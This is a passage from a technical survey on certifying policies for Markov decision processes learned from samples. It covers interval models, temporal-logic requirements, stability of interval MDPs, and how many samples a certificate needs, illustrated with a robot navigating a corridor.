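| Model | States | True value | Width, support known | Width, black box | Steps, 2014 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.108 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 10^338 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 10^1,801 |
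| zeroconf | 670 | about 0 | 0.00007 | 0.06 | 10^5,998 |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.29 | 10^1,888 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 10^9,947 |
| rabin | 27,766 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 10^110,097 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 1 | 10^129,430 |

At a billion steps per second, 10^26 steps would take about the age of the universe. The smallest count in the paper, 10^17 steps, would take about three years. The paper lists that count beside a model with 1,023 states, but it probably belongs to the 7-state version of the same model. In 2024, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues extended and corrected the 2014 paper in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. They describe this algorithm's main contribution as proving that such a guarantee is possible. While fixing errors in their own earlier proofs, they also found problems in the original paper on delayed Q-learning.

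With known support (strictly, a known number of successors for each pair), the 2019 program produced intervals narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 problems. On eight it found the exact answer, which is 1 in every case. As with the sticky door, a designer who knows the support can establish this from the graph, so these eight results are weak evidence of how well the program estimates probabilities. The results for consensus, csma, pacman and firewire are better evidence, because their true values lie between 0 and 1. Known support does not always lead to a narrow interval, however. In an additional test in the appendix, on a Markov chain with only 41 states and a true value of 0.7, the final interval was [0.11, 0.99].

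In the black-box setting, the interval's width fell below 0.1 on 6 of the 16 problems and remained at 1 on 5. On four of those five, the program did not finish its first simulation phase in 30 minutes. On the wlan model, the leftover probability widened the interval from [1, 1] with known support to [0.13, 1] without it.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because later work has improved on the program's statistics.

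### Guessing the smallest probability

A designer who doesn't know p_min can try smaller and smaller guesses. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a learning algorithm that does this in stages. In stage k, it assumes p_min is 1/2^k and aims for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with error probability at most 1/2^k. It then simulates the system, builds a partial model with the same lower estimates and leftover rule as the 2019 algorithm, and outputs the policy that looks best.

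The proof that this eventually succeeds has three parts:

1. From some stage on, the guess is no larger than the true p_min. Each stage after that returns a near-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, given enough simulations.
2. There are finitely many policies that fix one action per state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy of this kind must be exactly optimal.
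3. The error probabilities of all stages have a finite sum. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

With probability 1, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies from some stage on. This guarantee is stronger than that of an earlier method, which converted the problem to average rewards and guaranteed only that the values converge to the optimum. Palasamudram and colleagues also report that the algorithm found optimal policies quickly on standard benchmarks.

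However, the learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the true p_min and on the gap between the policies. If the rarest transition has probability one in a million, the guess first becomes small enough at stage 20. A designer who stops at stage 10 has assumed a smallest probability of about 0.001, and the data may not show that this is wrong. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit, and a designer who must certify a policy after finitely many samples still needs to justify a value for p_min or know the support.

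## From reaching a goal to full linear temporal logic

Robust value iteration computes the worst-case probability of reaching a set of states. A requirement such as "visit the dock again and again and never enter the stairwell" cannot be expressed directly in that form. The standard solution is to track the requirement with a small automaton and add the automaton's state to the model, so that the requirement becomes one of reaching certain states in the larger model.

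### From a formula to an automaton

Suppose the robot's run no longer ends at the dock. The robot drives from the dock to a store room next door and back, and neither drive passes the stairwell. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the requirement is GF dock ∧ G ¬stairwell. GF dock means that the robot will always visit the dock again, so it visits the dock infinitely often.

An automaton has finitely many states and moves between them as it reads the labels of the run. Three states are enough for this formula:

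| Automaton state | When the automaton is in it | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The robot is neither at the dock nor in the stairwell | 1 |
| Docked | The robot is at the dock | 2 |
| Fallen | The robot has entered the stairwell at some point | 1 |

The automaton accepts a run if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even, which is called the parity condition. Here the condition holds exactly when the robot docks infinitely often and never falls. Parity automata can express every LTL formula, and the larger class of properties they cover is called ω-regular.

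The translation can produce a very large automaton. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes the growth from formula to automaton as exponential, and the automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning it sometimes has a choice of next state. Removing these choices adds a second exponential increase. According to Bahmani and colleagues, a nondeterministic automaton with s states can require (s!)² states afterwards, which is 14,400 for s = 5. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes restricting the formulas to simpler fragments of LTL as a successful way to limit this growth.

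### Combining the automaton with the interval model

The product model has a state for each pair of a building state and an automaton state. Its transitions have the same probability intervals as the building's, and the labels determine how the automaton state changes. The building now has 13 states and the automaton has 3, so the product has 39 states, of which the robot can reach 13.

The automaton adds no unknown probabilities, so the error budget still covers only the robot's 11 intervals. Nature may choose different probabilities for the same corridor cell in different automaton states, which can lower the floor, but the floor remains valid. A policy for the product may depend on the automaton's state, so the robot has to keep track of that state as it drives.

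With probability 1, a run of an ordinary MDP eventually stays in some end component and visits all of that component's states infinitely often. An end component is accepting if its highest colour is even. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

In the building, the dock and the store room form an accepting end component, and the stairwell forms a rejecting one. The lower bound for the corridor policy is therefore its lower bound on the probability of reaching the dock, which is 0.80 with Clopper–Pearson intervals. If the robot had to return through the corridor after each visit, the stairwell would be the only end component. The robot would survive ten trips with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and survive forever with probability 0.

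If a finite run is enough to determine whether the formula holds, the end components are unnecessary. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) describes the usual four steps for such formulas: build the automaton, form the product, compute the worst-case probability of reaching an accepting state, and translate the result back to the original system.

### Probabilities inside the formula: PCTL

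An LTL formula describes a single run, and the probability that a run satisfies it is computed separately. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes states and includes the probability in the formula. For example, P≥0.8 [¬stairwell U dock], where U means "until", holds in a state if the probability of reaching the dock from there without a fall is at least 0.8. PCTL formulas can be nested, for example to require that the robot, wherever it goes, always keeps at least a 0.8 chance of docking within 20 steps.

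A program checks a PCTL formula from the inside out. It marks the states that satisfy the innermost part and uses the marks as labels for the next part. This requires no automaton, but each temporal operator must have its own probability threshold.

In 2013, Puggelli, Li and colleagues published a polynomial-time PCTL check for MDPs with convex uncertainty sets, which include intervals. PCTL makes the problem easier because a threshold must hold for every policy as well as every choice of nature, so the program solves a single minimisation over both. Suilen and colleagues explain that duality turns this kind of problem into a manageable linear program, whereas the obvious linear programming formulation for a policy playing against nature is not convex.

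*Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) first reduces the model by merging states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas. The merging takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of uncertain branches.

With learned intervals, only a positive answer is conclusive. The corridor fails the 0.85 threshold on the Clopper–Pearson intervals because its lower bound is 0.80, although its true value is 0.904. If the formula contains a negation, the program also needs the upper bounds, because a state that fails the robust check may still satisfy the inner formula.

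### When nature can delete a transition

Finding end components requires knowing which transitions exist. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above 0 or is impossible. In a stable model, nature can change the probabilities but not the graph. Each time the system visits a state, every possible transition occurs with at least its lower-bound probability, so a system that returns to the state infinitely often takes each of them infinitely often. The end components are therefore those of an ordinary MDP, and it only remains to compute the worst-case probability of reaching the accepting ones.

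If some intervals run from 0 to a positive number, nature can delete those transitions. The example that Bahmani and colleagues give looks like this in the robot's terms. The robot stands at a dock and must keep visiting a dock forever without falling. It has two actions:

- **Try the gate.** The gate opens with a probability between 0 and 0.1. If it stays shut, the robot remains at the dock. If it opens, the robot enters a hallway, from which it reaches a second, permanently safe dock with probability 2/3 and falls with probability 1/3.
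- **Take the lift.** The robot reaches the second dock with probability 1/3 and falls with probability 2/3.

The second dock is the only state from which the robot can succeed with probability 1. If the robot keeps trying the gate, nature can keep it shut so that the robot never reaches the second dock. The robot's best option is therefore the lift, which takes it there with probability 1/3.

Trying the gate forever is still the better policy. If nature keeps the gate shut, the robot stays at the first dock, which satisfies the requirement. If nature opens it, the robot succeeds with probability 2/3. So the policy's robust value is 2/3, but a program that only maximises the chance of reaching the surely winning states would report 1/3 and choose the lift.

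That mistake is safe because it gives a floor that is too low, but the opposite mistake is dangerous. Suppose the robot is locked in a room and the door to the dock opens with a probability between 0 and 0.1 per try. A program that assumes the door can always open reports that the robot reaches the dock with probability 1. But nature can set the door's probability of opening to 0, so the robust value is 0.

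### Which automata still work

For ordinary MDPs, a "good-for-MDPs" automaton often avoids the second exponential. It has choices, but the policy can make them without lowering the probability of satisfying the formula. Bahmani and colleagues show that these automata also work for stable interval MDPs, while unstable ones need "good-for-games" automata, whose choices can be made from the past alone, whatever an opponent does next. Deterministic automata are good-for-games because they have no choices.

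The gate example shows why. Let the requirement be FG dock, "from some point on, always at a dock". A simple automaton guesses when that point has come and rejects the run if the robot is ever away from a dock afterwards. If the policy guesses at the first dock, nature opens the gate and the robot enters the hallway, so the automaton rejects. If the policy never guesses, nature keeps the gate shut and the automaton never accepts. Trying the gate is therefore worth 0 in the product. The best policy in the product takes the lift and guesses at the second dock, which gives the product value 1/3, although the requirement has value 2/3.

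If the gate's probability were between 0.001 and 0.1, the gate would certainly open eventually. The policy could wait to guess until the robot reached the second dock, and the product would give the correct 2/3. A deterministic parity automaton works in both cases. It makes no guess, and uses colour 2 at a dock and colour 3 elsewhere.

### Solving the unstable case exactly

Bahmani and colleagues turn an unstable model into a game in which nature picks a corner of the uncertainty set. The number of corners can be exponential. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, avoid listing them and allow lower bounds of 0. For a fixed policy, their method works on the product as follows:

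1. Find the sets of states in which nature can keep the run forever.
2. If the highest colour in such a set is odd, nature can violate the requirement there with probability 1. If it is even, remove the states with that colour and search the rest again.
3. Compute the highest probability with which nature can reach any of the sets where it wins. The policy's robust value is 1 minus this probability.

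The third step is a single linear program whose variables are the expected numbers of visits to each state and uses of each transition. The intervals become linear constraints on the ratio of uses to visits. For the policy that always tries the gate, nature wins only in the stairwell and can reach it with probability at most 1/3, which gives the correct lower bound of 2/3.

Finding the best policy is harder, because both the policy and nature then have choices. Asadi and colleagues start with any policy and improve it repeatedly. If no single action raises a state's value, the program also checks whether the policy could win with probability 1 against a nature that keeps the run among states of equal value. This second check is necessary in the gate example. If the robot's initial policy is to take the lift, trying the gate once has the same worst-case value of 1/3, because nature can return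 the robot to the dock, but trying the gate forever is better.

### What it costs

The table gives the worst-case costs. "Is it certain?" asks whether the best robust value is 1.

| Problem | Intervals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is it certain? Good-for-MDPs automaton | Stable | Polynomial in model and automaton |
| Is it certain? Any Büchi automaton (colours 1 and 2 only) | Stable | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the automaton |
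| Is it certain? LTL formula | Any | Doubly exponential (2EXPTIME-complete) |
| Exact value of a fixed policy, on the product | Any | Polynomial |
| Does the best policy reach a given value, on the product? | Any | In NP ∩ coNP, no polynomial algorithm known |

Ordinary MDPs have the same doubly exponential complexity, so it comes from the formula rather than the intervals. With a fixed policy and a small automaton, the computation required is modest.

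Bahmani and colleagues tested their two algorithms for stable models on a drone with 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, and on a space shuttle with 3,200 to 7,200 states and up to 6 million transitions. Their plots of the running times show that computing the probabilities took most of the time and finding the surely winning states took little. "Eventually reach the target" was among the fast formulas. "Eventually stay at the target forever and never deadlock" was consistently among the slowest, because it needs a larger automaton.

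The paper gives conflicting accounts of which algorithm is faster. The main text describes the algorithm that improves nature's choices round by round as sometimes slower than value iteration, but the appendix describes it as consistently faster on the drone. For certificates, it matters more that this algorithm's values approach the robust value from above, so a program that stops early reports a floor that is too high. Value iteration approaches the robust value from below. Bahmani and colleagues also shrink value iteration's upper sequence by a constant factor each round so that the two sequences meet. The upper sequence is then no longer a true upper bound, but the reported floor remains valid.

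On models with lower bounds of 0, which method is faster depends on the number of successors. With a limit of 120 seconds, Asadi and colleagues' method solved inventory problems with about 1,200 states, while the game that lists the corners ran out of time at a few hundred states. On a slippery grid with at most three successors per action, the game was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

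Deciding whether a requirement can be met with probability 1 is easier than computing the probability of meeting it. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested algorithms for the first problem on grids of up to 2,500 cells, where the requirement was to alternate forever between the two sides. Their simpler algorithm solved all 135 instances, in 5 to 8 seconds on average.

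### Are learned models stable?

Bahmani and colleagues conclude that interval models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model. But a positive frequency does not guarantee a positive lower bound. For example, the robot's Hoeffding interval for a fall includes 0. Clopper–Pearson intervals and confidence sequences built from bets exclude 0 as soon as a transition has occurred once.

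Transitions that have not occurred are the main difficulty. After 1,000 passes without a fall, the Clopper–Pearson interval for a fall is [0, 0.006], which makes the model unstable unless the designer leaves the fall out. Leaving it out assumes a fall is impossible because none was observed, which carries the same risk of a false certificate as assuming too large a p_min.

The paper's appendix does not support the remark in general either. One theorem covers systems with known linear dynamics and unknown noise, where one can tell from the dynamics which transitions are possible. According to this theorem, the number of samples can be chosen so that every interval either is exactly 0 or excludes 0, but that number depends on the smallest transition probability, which is unknown. The other theorem covers unknown nonlinear dynamics, and there the intervals may include 0.

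According to the abstract, the guarantees for learned models are probabilistic, but neither theorem includes a confidence level or a number of samples. The confidence level has to come from the containment argument, which applies to every formula because it concerns only the transition probabilities.

### Replacing zero by a small ε

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming that the support is known. As Schnitzer and colleagues describe, one can then replace each lower bound of 0 with a sufficiently small ε > 0, which makes the model stable. The possible successors of a state–action pair without data also get the lower bound ε.

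The repair assumes that the transition exists and that its true probability is at least ε. If the locked door is welded shut, the repaired model still gives a lower bound of 1 on the robot's probability of reaching the dock, although the true probability is 0.

A wrong ε matters when two rare events compete. Suppose each push opens the door with a probability p between 0 and 0.1 and burns out the motor with probability 0.001. The robot then gets through with probability p/(p + 0.001). With ε = 0.001, the certified lower bound on this probability is 0.5. If the true p is 0.0001, the robot gets through with probability 0.09, so the certificate is false. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.001, which is valid but nearly useless. If the motor could not burn out, the bound would be 1 for every ε.

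A designer who knows the support can therefore choose an extremely small ε without collecting more samples. By contrast, using p_min to rule out unseen transitions requires more data when p_min is smaller. The practical limits are rounding errors and the number of rounds that value iteration needs when some transitions are very rare.

The repair raises the floor only where nature would harm the policy by deleting a transition, not where a harmful transition may exist. If the designer cannot rule out a fall on the drive between the dock and the store room, and 1,000 safe drives give an interval of [0, 0.006] for the probability of a fall, nature can choose 0.006 on every drive. The floor for visiting the dock again and again then drops from 0.80 to 0.

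## How many samples a certificate needs

With 1,000 samples of each state–action pair, the robot's designer can certify a lower bound of 0.80 for a corridor whose true value is 0.904. How many more samples the designer needs to raise that bound depends on how fast the intervals shrink and how much a small error in one probability changes the value over a whole run. The designer can calculate both if the sample size is fixed in advance. Monitoring the data as it arrives requires a confidence sequence, and therefore somewhat more samples.

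### Samples for one interval

Solving Hoeffding's formula for the sample size gives the number of samples a pair needs for half-width w:

N ≥ ln(2/δ_T) / (2w²)

For the robot's 11 intervals, with δ = 0.05 and w = 0.01, that is about 30,400 samples per pair, or 335,000 in all. A system with a million pairs and one interval for each needs about 87,500 samples per pair, less than three times as many, but the total is 87.5 billion. The count per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, but the total is that count multiplied by the number of pairs. The count per pair also grows slowly as δ shrinks. For the robot, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises it from 30,400 to 84,500.

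For probabilities near 0 or 1, Clopper–Pearson intervals need far fewer samples than Hoeffding's. If about 610 samples from a cell include no falls, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the chance of a fall is below 0.01. If the robot falls 1% of the time, estimating that rate to within 0.001 takes 3 million samples with Hoeffding's formula and fewer than 90,000 with Clopper–Pearson. Kueffner and colleagues aim to use as few samples as possible but deliberately leave that phrase vague because the number needed depends heavily on the shape of the unknown distribution.

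The sample count grows faster with the number of successors than the logarithm suggests. One batch of samples serves all successors of a state-action pair, but nature can use the error in every interval at once. With five good and five bad successors and Hoeffding intervals of half-width w, nature can move up to 5w of probability from the good ones to the bad ones. Keeping this to at most 0.01 requires a half-width of 0.002, which takes about 1.05 million samples. The L1 ball needs about 62,000 for the same limit. In general, the count grows with the square of the number of successors for Hoeffding intervals and in proportion to it for the ball.

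### From interval width to an error in the value

Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that knowing every transition probability to within ε does not mean knowing the value to within ε, because errors accumulate along a run.

Let V be a policy's true value and V′ its floor. Let P be the true distribution at the pair that the policy uses in state s, and P′ the one that nature picks. Then

V(s) − V′(s) = Σ P(s′)·(V(s′) − V′(s′)) + Σ (P(s′) − P′(s′))·V′(s′)

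The first sum is the average gap at the next state, and the second is the loss that nature adds in this state. Applying the equation at each following state until the run ends shows that the gap at the start is the expected number of visits to each state in the true system times the loss per visit, summed over all states.

The loss per visit is at most m, the amount of probability by which nature's distribution differs from the true one, because values lie between 0 and 1. If the property has a time limit of H steps, a run makes at most H visits, so the gap is at most H·m. With two successors, m is at most 2w, because the observed frequency may be too low by w and nature may subtract another w. To bring the floor within ε of the true value, the designer therefore needs w = ε/(2H), or

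N ≥ 2H² ln(2/δ_T) / ε²

For the corridor, with H = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 12 million samples per pair, which is enough even for the unluckiest data the intervals allow. If the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, about 2.5 million are enough with Hoeffding's interval and about 72,000 with the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The large gap between the last two figures comes from the length of the route. Suppose a run fails with total probability F, spread evenly over H steps. Each step then fails with probability F/H, and an interval that adapts to small probabilities has a half-width of roughly √(2(F/H)·ln(2/δ_T)/N). Over H steps the loss adds up to √(2HF·ln(2/δ_T)/N), so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to H instead of H². By this estimate, Hoeffding's interval needs about H/(4F) times as many samples. That factor is 25 for the corridor, a little below the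 actual factor, and would be 2,500 for a route of 1,000 steps with the same total risk.

When a property has no time limit, the expected number of steps before a run ends replaces H, so runs must end. *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) meets this requirement by restricting its method to systems that reach a goal state with probability 1 under every policy.

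### The robot from ten thousand to a million samples

The table gives the floors for both routes, with δ = 0.05 split over 11 intervals and counts equal to their expected values. The true values are 0.904 for the corridor and 0.88 for the bridge.

| Samples per pair | Corridor, Hoeffding | Bridge, Hoeffding | Corridor, Clopper–Pearson | Bridge, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.757 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.871 |
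| 100,000 | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.877 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.889 | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.879 |

A designer who picks the route with the higher floor switches to the corridor, the better route, after about 6,500 samples per pair with the Clopper–Pearson interval. With Hoeffding's interval, the switch takes about 330,000 samples per pair, roughly 50 times as many.

Real counts vary, so the switch does not happen at a fixed number of samples. At 10,000 samples per pair, the corridor's Clopper–Pearson floor is only 0.005 higher than the bridge's, and chance changes that difference by about as much. In roughly one data set out of eight, the bridge would still have the higher floor. The designer would then take the worse route, although both floors would nearly always be valid.

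If the building's owner requires a lower bound of 0.85, the corridor needs about 3,200 samples per pair with Clopper–Pearson and about 81,000 with Hoeffding.

### When a run can take millions of steps

The expected length of a run can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose a robot must pass n gates in a row. At each gate, it gets through with probability ½ and otherwise returns to the first. It needs 2^(n+1) − 2 steps on average to reach the end, which is about 2,000 for 10 gates and 2.1 million for 20.

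If nothing else can happen, a long run is not a problem, because the robot eventually gets through with probability 1 whatever the exact probabilities are, as with the sticky door.

Now suppose that the motor may burn out at each step with a small probability x. An attempt that starts at the first gate takes about two steps, so it ends in a burnout with probability about 2x. It succeeds with probability about 2^(−n). The robot's value is therefore about

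2^(−n) / (2^(−n) + 2x) = 1 / (1 + 2^(n+1)·x)

With 20 gates, a burnout rate of one in two million halves the value. To certify a value of 0.9, the designer must show that the burnout rate x is below 5.3 × 10⁻⁸. If the motor in fact never burns out and the gates' probabilities are known, Clopper–Pearson requires 126 million samples per gate, or 2.5 billion in all, while Hoeffding's formula requires 1.2 × 10¹⁵ per gate. Each further gate doubles the Clopper–Pearson count and quadruples the Hoeffding count.

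The gates' own probabilities are much easier to learn, even though they now matter. If the interval for each gate is 0.49 to 0.51, nature can set them all to 0.49, which lengthens the robot's exposure by about half. An interval of that width takes about 33,000 samples per gate.

No formula that uses only the size of the system and its smallest probability, p_min, can rule out such chains. Budde and colleagues' argument bounds the expected time only by |S|/p_min^|S|, where |S| is the number of states. For a system with 5 states and p_min = 0.05, this bound is 16 million steps. They note that some systems come close to such a bound, and that finding a better one requires knowing the states and transitions.

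### Running one policy and counting successes

A designer who already has a policy can estimate its success probability without learning an interval model, by running it from start to finish many times and counting the successes. Each run is an independent trial that succeeds or fails, so Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 runs for ±0.01 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states.

For the robot, counting successes takes far fewer samples than learning the model. A Clopper–Pearson interval typically certifies a lower bound of 0.85 from fewer than 200 corridor runs, or under 2,000 steps. The interval MDP needs 3,200 samples in each of ten cells, or 32,000 in total. Certifying a value within 0.01 of the truth takes about 3,500 runs, or 33,000 steps, by counting and 720,000 samples with the interval MDP. In the chain of 20 gates, 36 runs without a burnout certify a lower bound of 0.9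 and take about 75 million steps, while the model needs 2.5 billion.

The intervals need more samples than whole runs do because they split the allowed failure probability δ among them, and because the certificate allows for the worst end of every interval at once. A whole run samples all the steps together, so their errors can cancel.

If the designer only needs to know whether the value exceeds a threshold such as 0.85, a sequential test can stop sampling as soon as the evidence is clear. Budde and colleagues describe the sequential probability ratio test as sound, provided the designer accepts wrong answers when the true value lies in a narrow band around the threshold.

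Counting successes also saves memory. The program can discard each run after recording its outcome, whereas a learned model may need memory that grows with the square of the number of states.

Without a time limit, however, the program needs something like the exit test to recognise when a run is over. Budde and colleagues note that such a test uses up part of δ and may require storing as many states as the system has. They avoid the problem by assuming that a run that misses the goal ends in a single state that it cannot leave, such as the robot's stairwell. Most benchmark models satisfy this assumption.

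The two methods also come from different situations. According to Kueffner and colleagues, engineers who simulate Markov chains usually know the model but find it too large to analyse. In that case simulated runs are fast, and speed is the goal. With an unknown MDP, the designer typically has to sample a system that is costly to run, so the number of samples matters most.

### What a learned model still adds

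Testing policies one by one takes many samples when each corridor cell offers two actions, because there are 1,024 policies to compare. Suppose every action has a pass probability of 0.99. To keep the whole comparison 95% reliable, the designer must give each policy 1/1,024 of δ. Each policy then needs about 15,000 runs for a floor within 0.01 of its value, or almost 150 million steps in total across all policies. The interval model has 20 state-action pairs and needs about 82,000 samples of each, or 1.6 million, and its floors hold for every policy at once.

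A designer who can sample any pair on demand can compare a fixed list of policies with fewer samples. The designer draws a batch of 20 outcomes, one for each pair. Each batch contains one complete run of every policy, which succeeds exactly when the ten outcomes the policy relies on are all passes. With 15,000 batches, or 300,000 samples, the designer has 15,000 runs of each policy. Runs of different policies within a batch are dependent, but the union bound doesn't require independence.

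*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) turns a similar idea, a tree of simulated outcomes that serves every policy, into a general bound. For a class Π of policies and runs of H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best in the class takes at most on the order of

(H·C(Π)/ε²) · ln(|Π|/δ)

samples. Here C(Π) is the spanning capacity, roughly the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies could between them reach at one step if transitions were deterministic. The paper also proves that no method can do with fewer than about C(Π)·ln(1/δ)/ε² in the worst case. The number of policies therefore enters only through a logarithm, and the number of states does not appear on its own.

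Batches do better than intervals on the corridor, but the designer has to list the policies and the property in advance so that δ covers them. Intervals don't require such a list. If the owner asks a year later how likely the robot is to reach the dock from the sixth cell, or to get through the first five cells, the designer only has to solve the model again.

A learned model also provides the optimistic bound, which tests of a single policy cannot. If the corridor policy has a floor of 0.896 and the optimistic bound is 0.911, the designer knows, at the chosen confidence, that no other policy in this building can improve on it by more than 0.015.

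The designer can combine the two methods by picking a policy with a rough model, without dividing δ, and then certifying that policy with fresh runs. Because the policy does not depend on the new data, the full δ is available for a single interval, and a mistake in the model can lead to a worse policy but not to a false certificate. This seems to me the best use of a limited number of samples whenever runs end and the designer needs a certificate for only one policy and one property.

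### Minimax bounds for discounted rewards

Research on reinforcement learning has worked out how many samples a learner needs in a related problem, where it maximises a discounted reward. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. This is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, so 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the run's expected length. The learner has a generative model, so it can sample any state-action pair on demand. A minimax bound gives the number of samples the best possible method needs on the hardest environment of a given size.

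Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that estimating the best achievable values to within ε takes on the order of

X·ln(X/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total, where X is the number of state–action pairs, and that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Learning every transition well enough for a robust bound takes many more. If each pair has d successors and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and errors add up over 1/(1 − γ) steps. Keeping the total below ε takes on the order of X·d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, leaving out logarithms. With d = 100 and γ = 0.99, that is 10,000 times the minimax count.

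The saving has two parts:

- **One fixed value function.** The learner does not need the whole distribution at each pair, only the average of the best policy's values over the next states. These values do not depend on the data, so the average behaves like an ordinary sample mean, and the factor d disappears.
- **Limited total variation.** The total reward of a run can vary only so much. If it varies greatly at some steps, it must vary little at others, so the errors cannot all be large. This removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ), much as the corridor's count grew with H instead of H² once the intervals took account of how rarely each cell fails.

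The simplest approach is to replace the unknown probabilities with the observed frequencies and find the best policy for that model. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) prove in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* that the resulting policy is as good as any method can guarantee from the same number of samples. An earlier algorithm that builds no model had already reached this standard.

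In the corridor, suppose the designer estimates the value by multiplying the ten observed frequencies. By the usual normal approximation, the product is within 0.01 of the true value 95% of the time after about 3,200 samples per pair, compared with 72,000 for the interval floor. Splitting δ over 11 intervals accounts for a factor of about 2. Most of the rest is a factor of 10, because the floor is computed for the worst case, where all ten errors go in the same direction, while in the product they partly cancel.

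Only some of this carries over to certificates. The lower bounds do, so if the designer wants to bracket the optimum in every environment, the total number of samples must depend on the number of pairs, whatever statistical method is used. The upper bounds are harder to use because a certificate needs a number that the designer can subtract from an estimate, and a rate with an unspecified constant does not supply one. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) settles the minimax count for discounted and average rewards up to absolute constants, for one version of the generative model, and calls the setting highly idealized. A reach-avoid property without a time limit also has no discount factor, so the designer would have to replace 1/(1 − γ) with the expected length of a run, which is unknown and, as the gates show, can be enormous.

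The value test of Kueffner and colleagues also estimates one average instead of many probabilities, but it still needs more samples for each extra successor because it has to cover all value functions at once.

### A radius that does not shrink

Some papers on robust MDPs instead count the samples needed to find the policy with the best worst-case value over an uncertainty set. Suilen and colleagues define a robust MDP by such a set, which comes with the model. If the designer expects conditions to change after the data collection, the set can be a region of fixed radius around the unknown probabilities of the sampled system. More data gives a better estimate of the region's centre but does not make the region smaller.

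Suppose the designer fears that every pass probability may later drop by 0.01. Even with unlimited data, the corridor's floor is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 and the bridge's is 0.87, so the bridge remains the better choice. With 10,000 samples per pair, the designer has to subtract both the statistical error and the 0.01, and the corridor's Clopper–Pearson floor falls from 0.876 to 0.791. We therefore can't use a sample count from this literature to determine how many samples an ordinary certificate needs, because the count is for a target below the policy's true value in the sampled system.

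## Getting more from each sample: guided sampling and shared parameters

The sample counts so far are based on sampling every state–action pair equally and learning each probability separately. A designer can often get more from each sample by sampling mainly the pairs that affect the property and by using known links between probabilities.

### Sampling where the property needs it

Each visit to a state reduces a policy's certified lower bound a little, so a wide interval in a state that the policy rarely visits has little effect on the bound.

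Suppose a route has 10 cells that every run passes and 990 side rooms, each of which a run enters with probability 0.001, and that a given interval half-width causes the same loss per visit in every state. Because half-widths shrink like 1/√N, the allocation that needs the fewest samples for a given total loss gives each state a number proportional to its expected visits raised to the power 2/3. A side room then gets 1/100 as many samples as a cell, and the total is about 1/15 of what equal counts would need. Running the policy, which samples each state in proportion to its visits, needs about 1/6 as many samples as equal counts.

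This works when the policy is fixed. A designer who is still looking for a policy doesn't know which states matter, so the sampler usually takes the action with the highest upper bound on its value in each state. Either the action is as good as its bound, or the new samples lower the bound and the sampler moves on to another action.

After 1,000 samples of each state–action pair, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 0.97 for the corridor and 0.907 for the bridge, so the sampler sends the robot down the corridor. The corridor's lower bound passes the bridge's lower bound of 0.848 after roughly 3,200 samples per cell. The corridor's upper bound is still about 0.91 after 100,000 samples per cell, so the bridge gets no further samples in that time. The designer does not need a more precise estimate of the bridge's value.

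Recomputing the bounds after every sample takes a lot of computation in a large model. Schnitzer and colleagues recompute them only when the count of some pair has doubled. A pair that reaches a million samples triggers about 20 recomputations.

### Why a partial model is still sound

Guided sampling leaves much of the system unexplored, but the bounds remain valid because every unexplored state starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, which hold for any probability. Each update replaces a state's bounds with weighted averages of its successors' bounds, and an average of valid lower bounds is a valid lower bound. The bounds stay valid regardless of the order of the updates or how many states are never updated.

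If the policy leaves the explored part with probability at most 0.02 in every model that fits the intervals, stopping early lowers its floor by at most 0.02 compared with including the unexplored part.

Brázdil and colleagues use this idea even when all the probabilities are known, because the model may be too large to build. Their program samples a path, building states as it reaches them, and updates the bounds only along that path. For some models it obtains tight bounds after building a small fraction of the states. The method needs an upper bound at all times to steer the sampling, so they cannot combine it with optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound only near the end. It must also find end components while it explores, since these can keep the upper bound at 1.

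With learned intervals, the designer also needs a confidence sequence, because a guided sampler lets the data decide how often it tries each pair.

### Sampling on a limited budget

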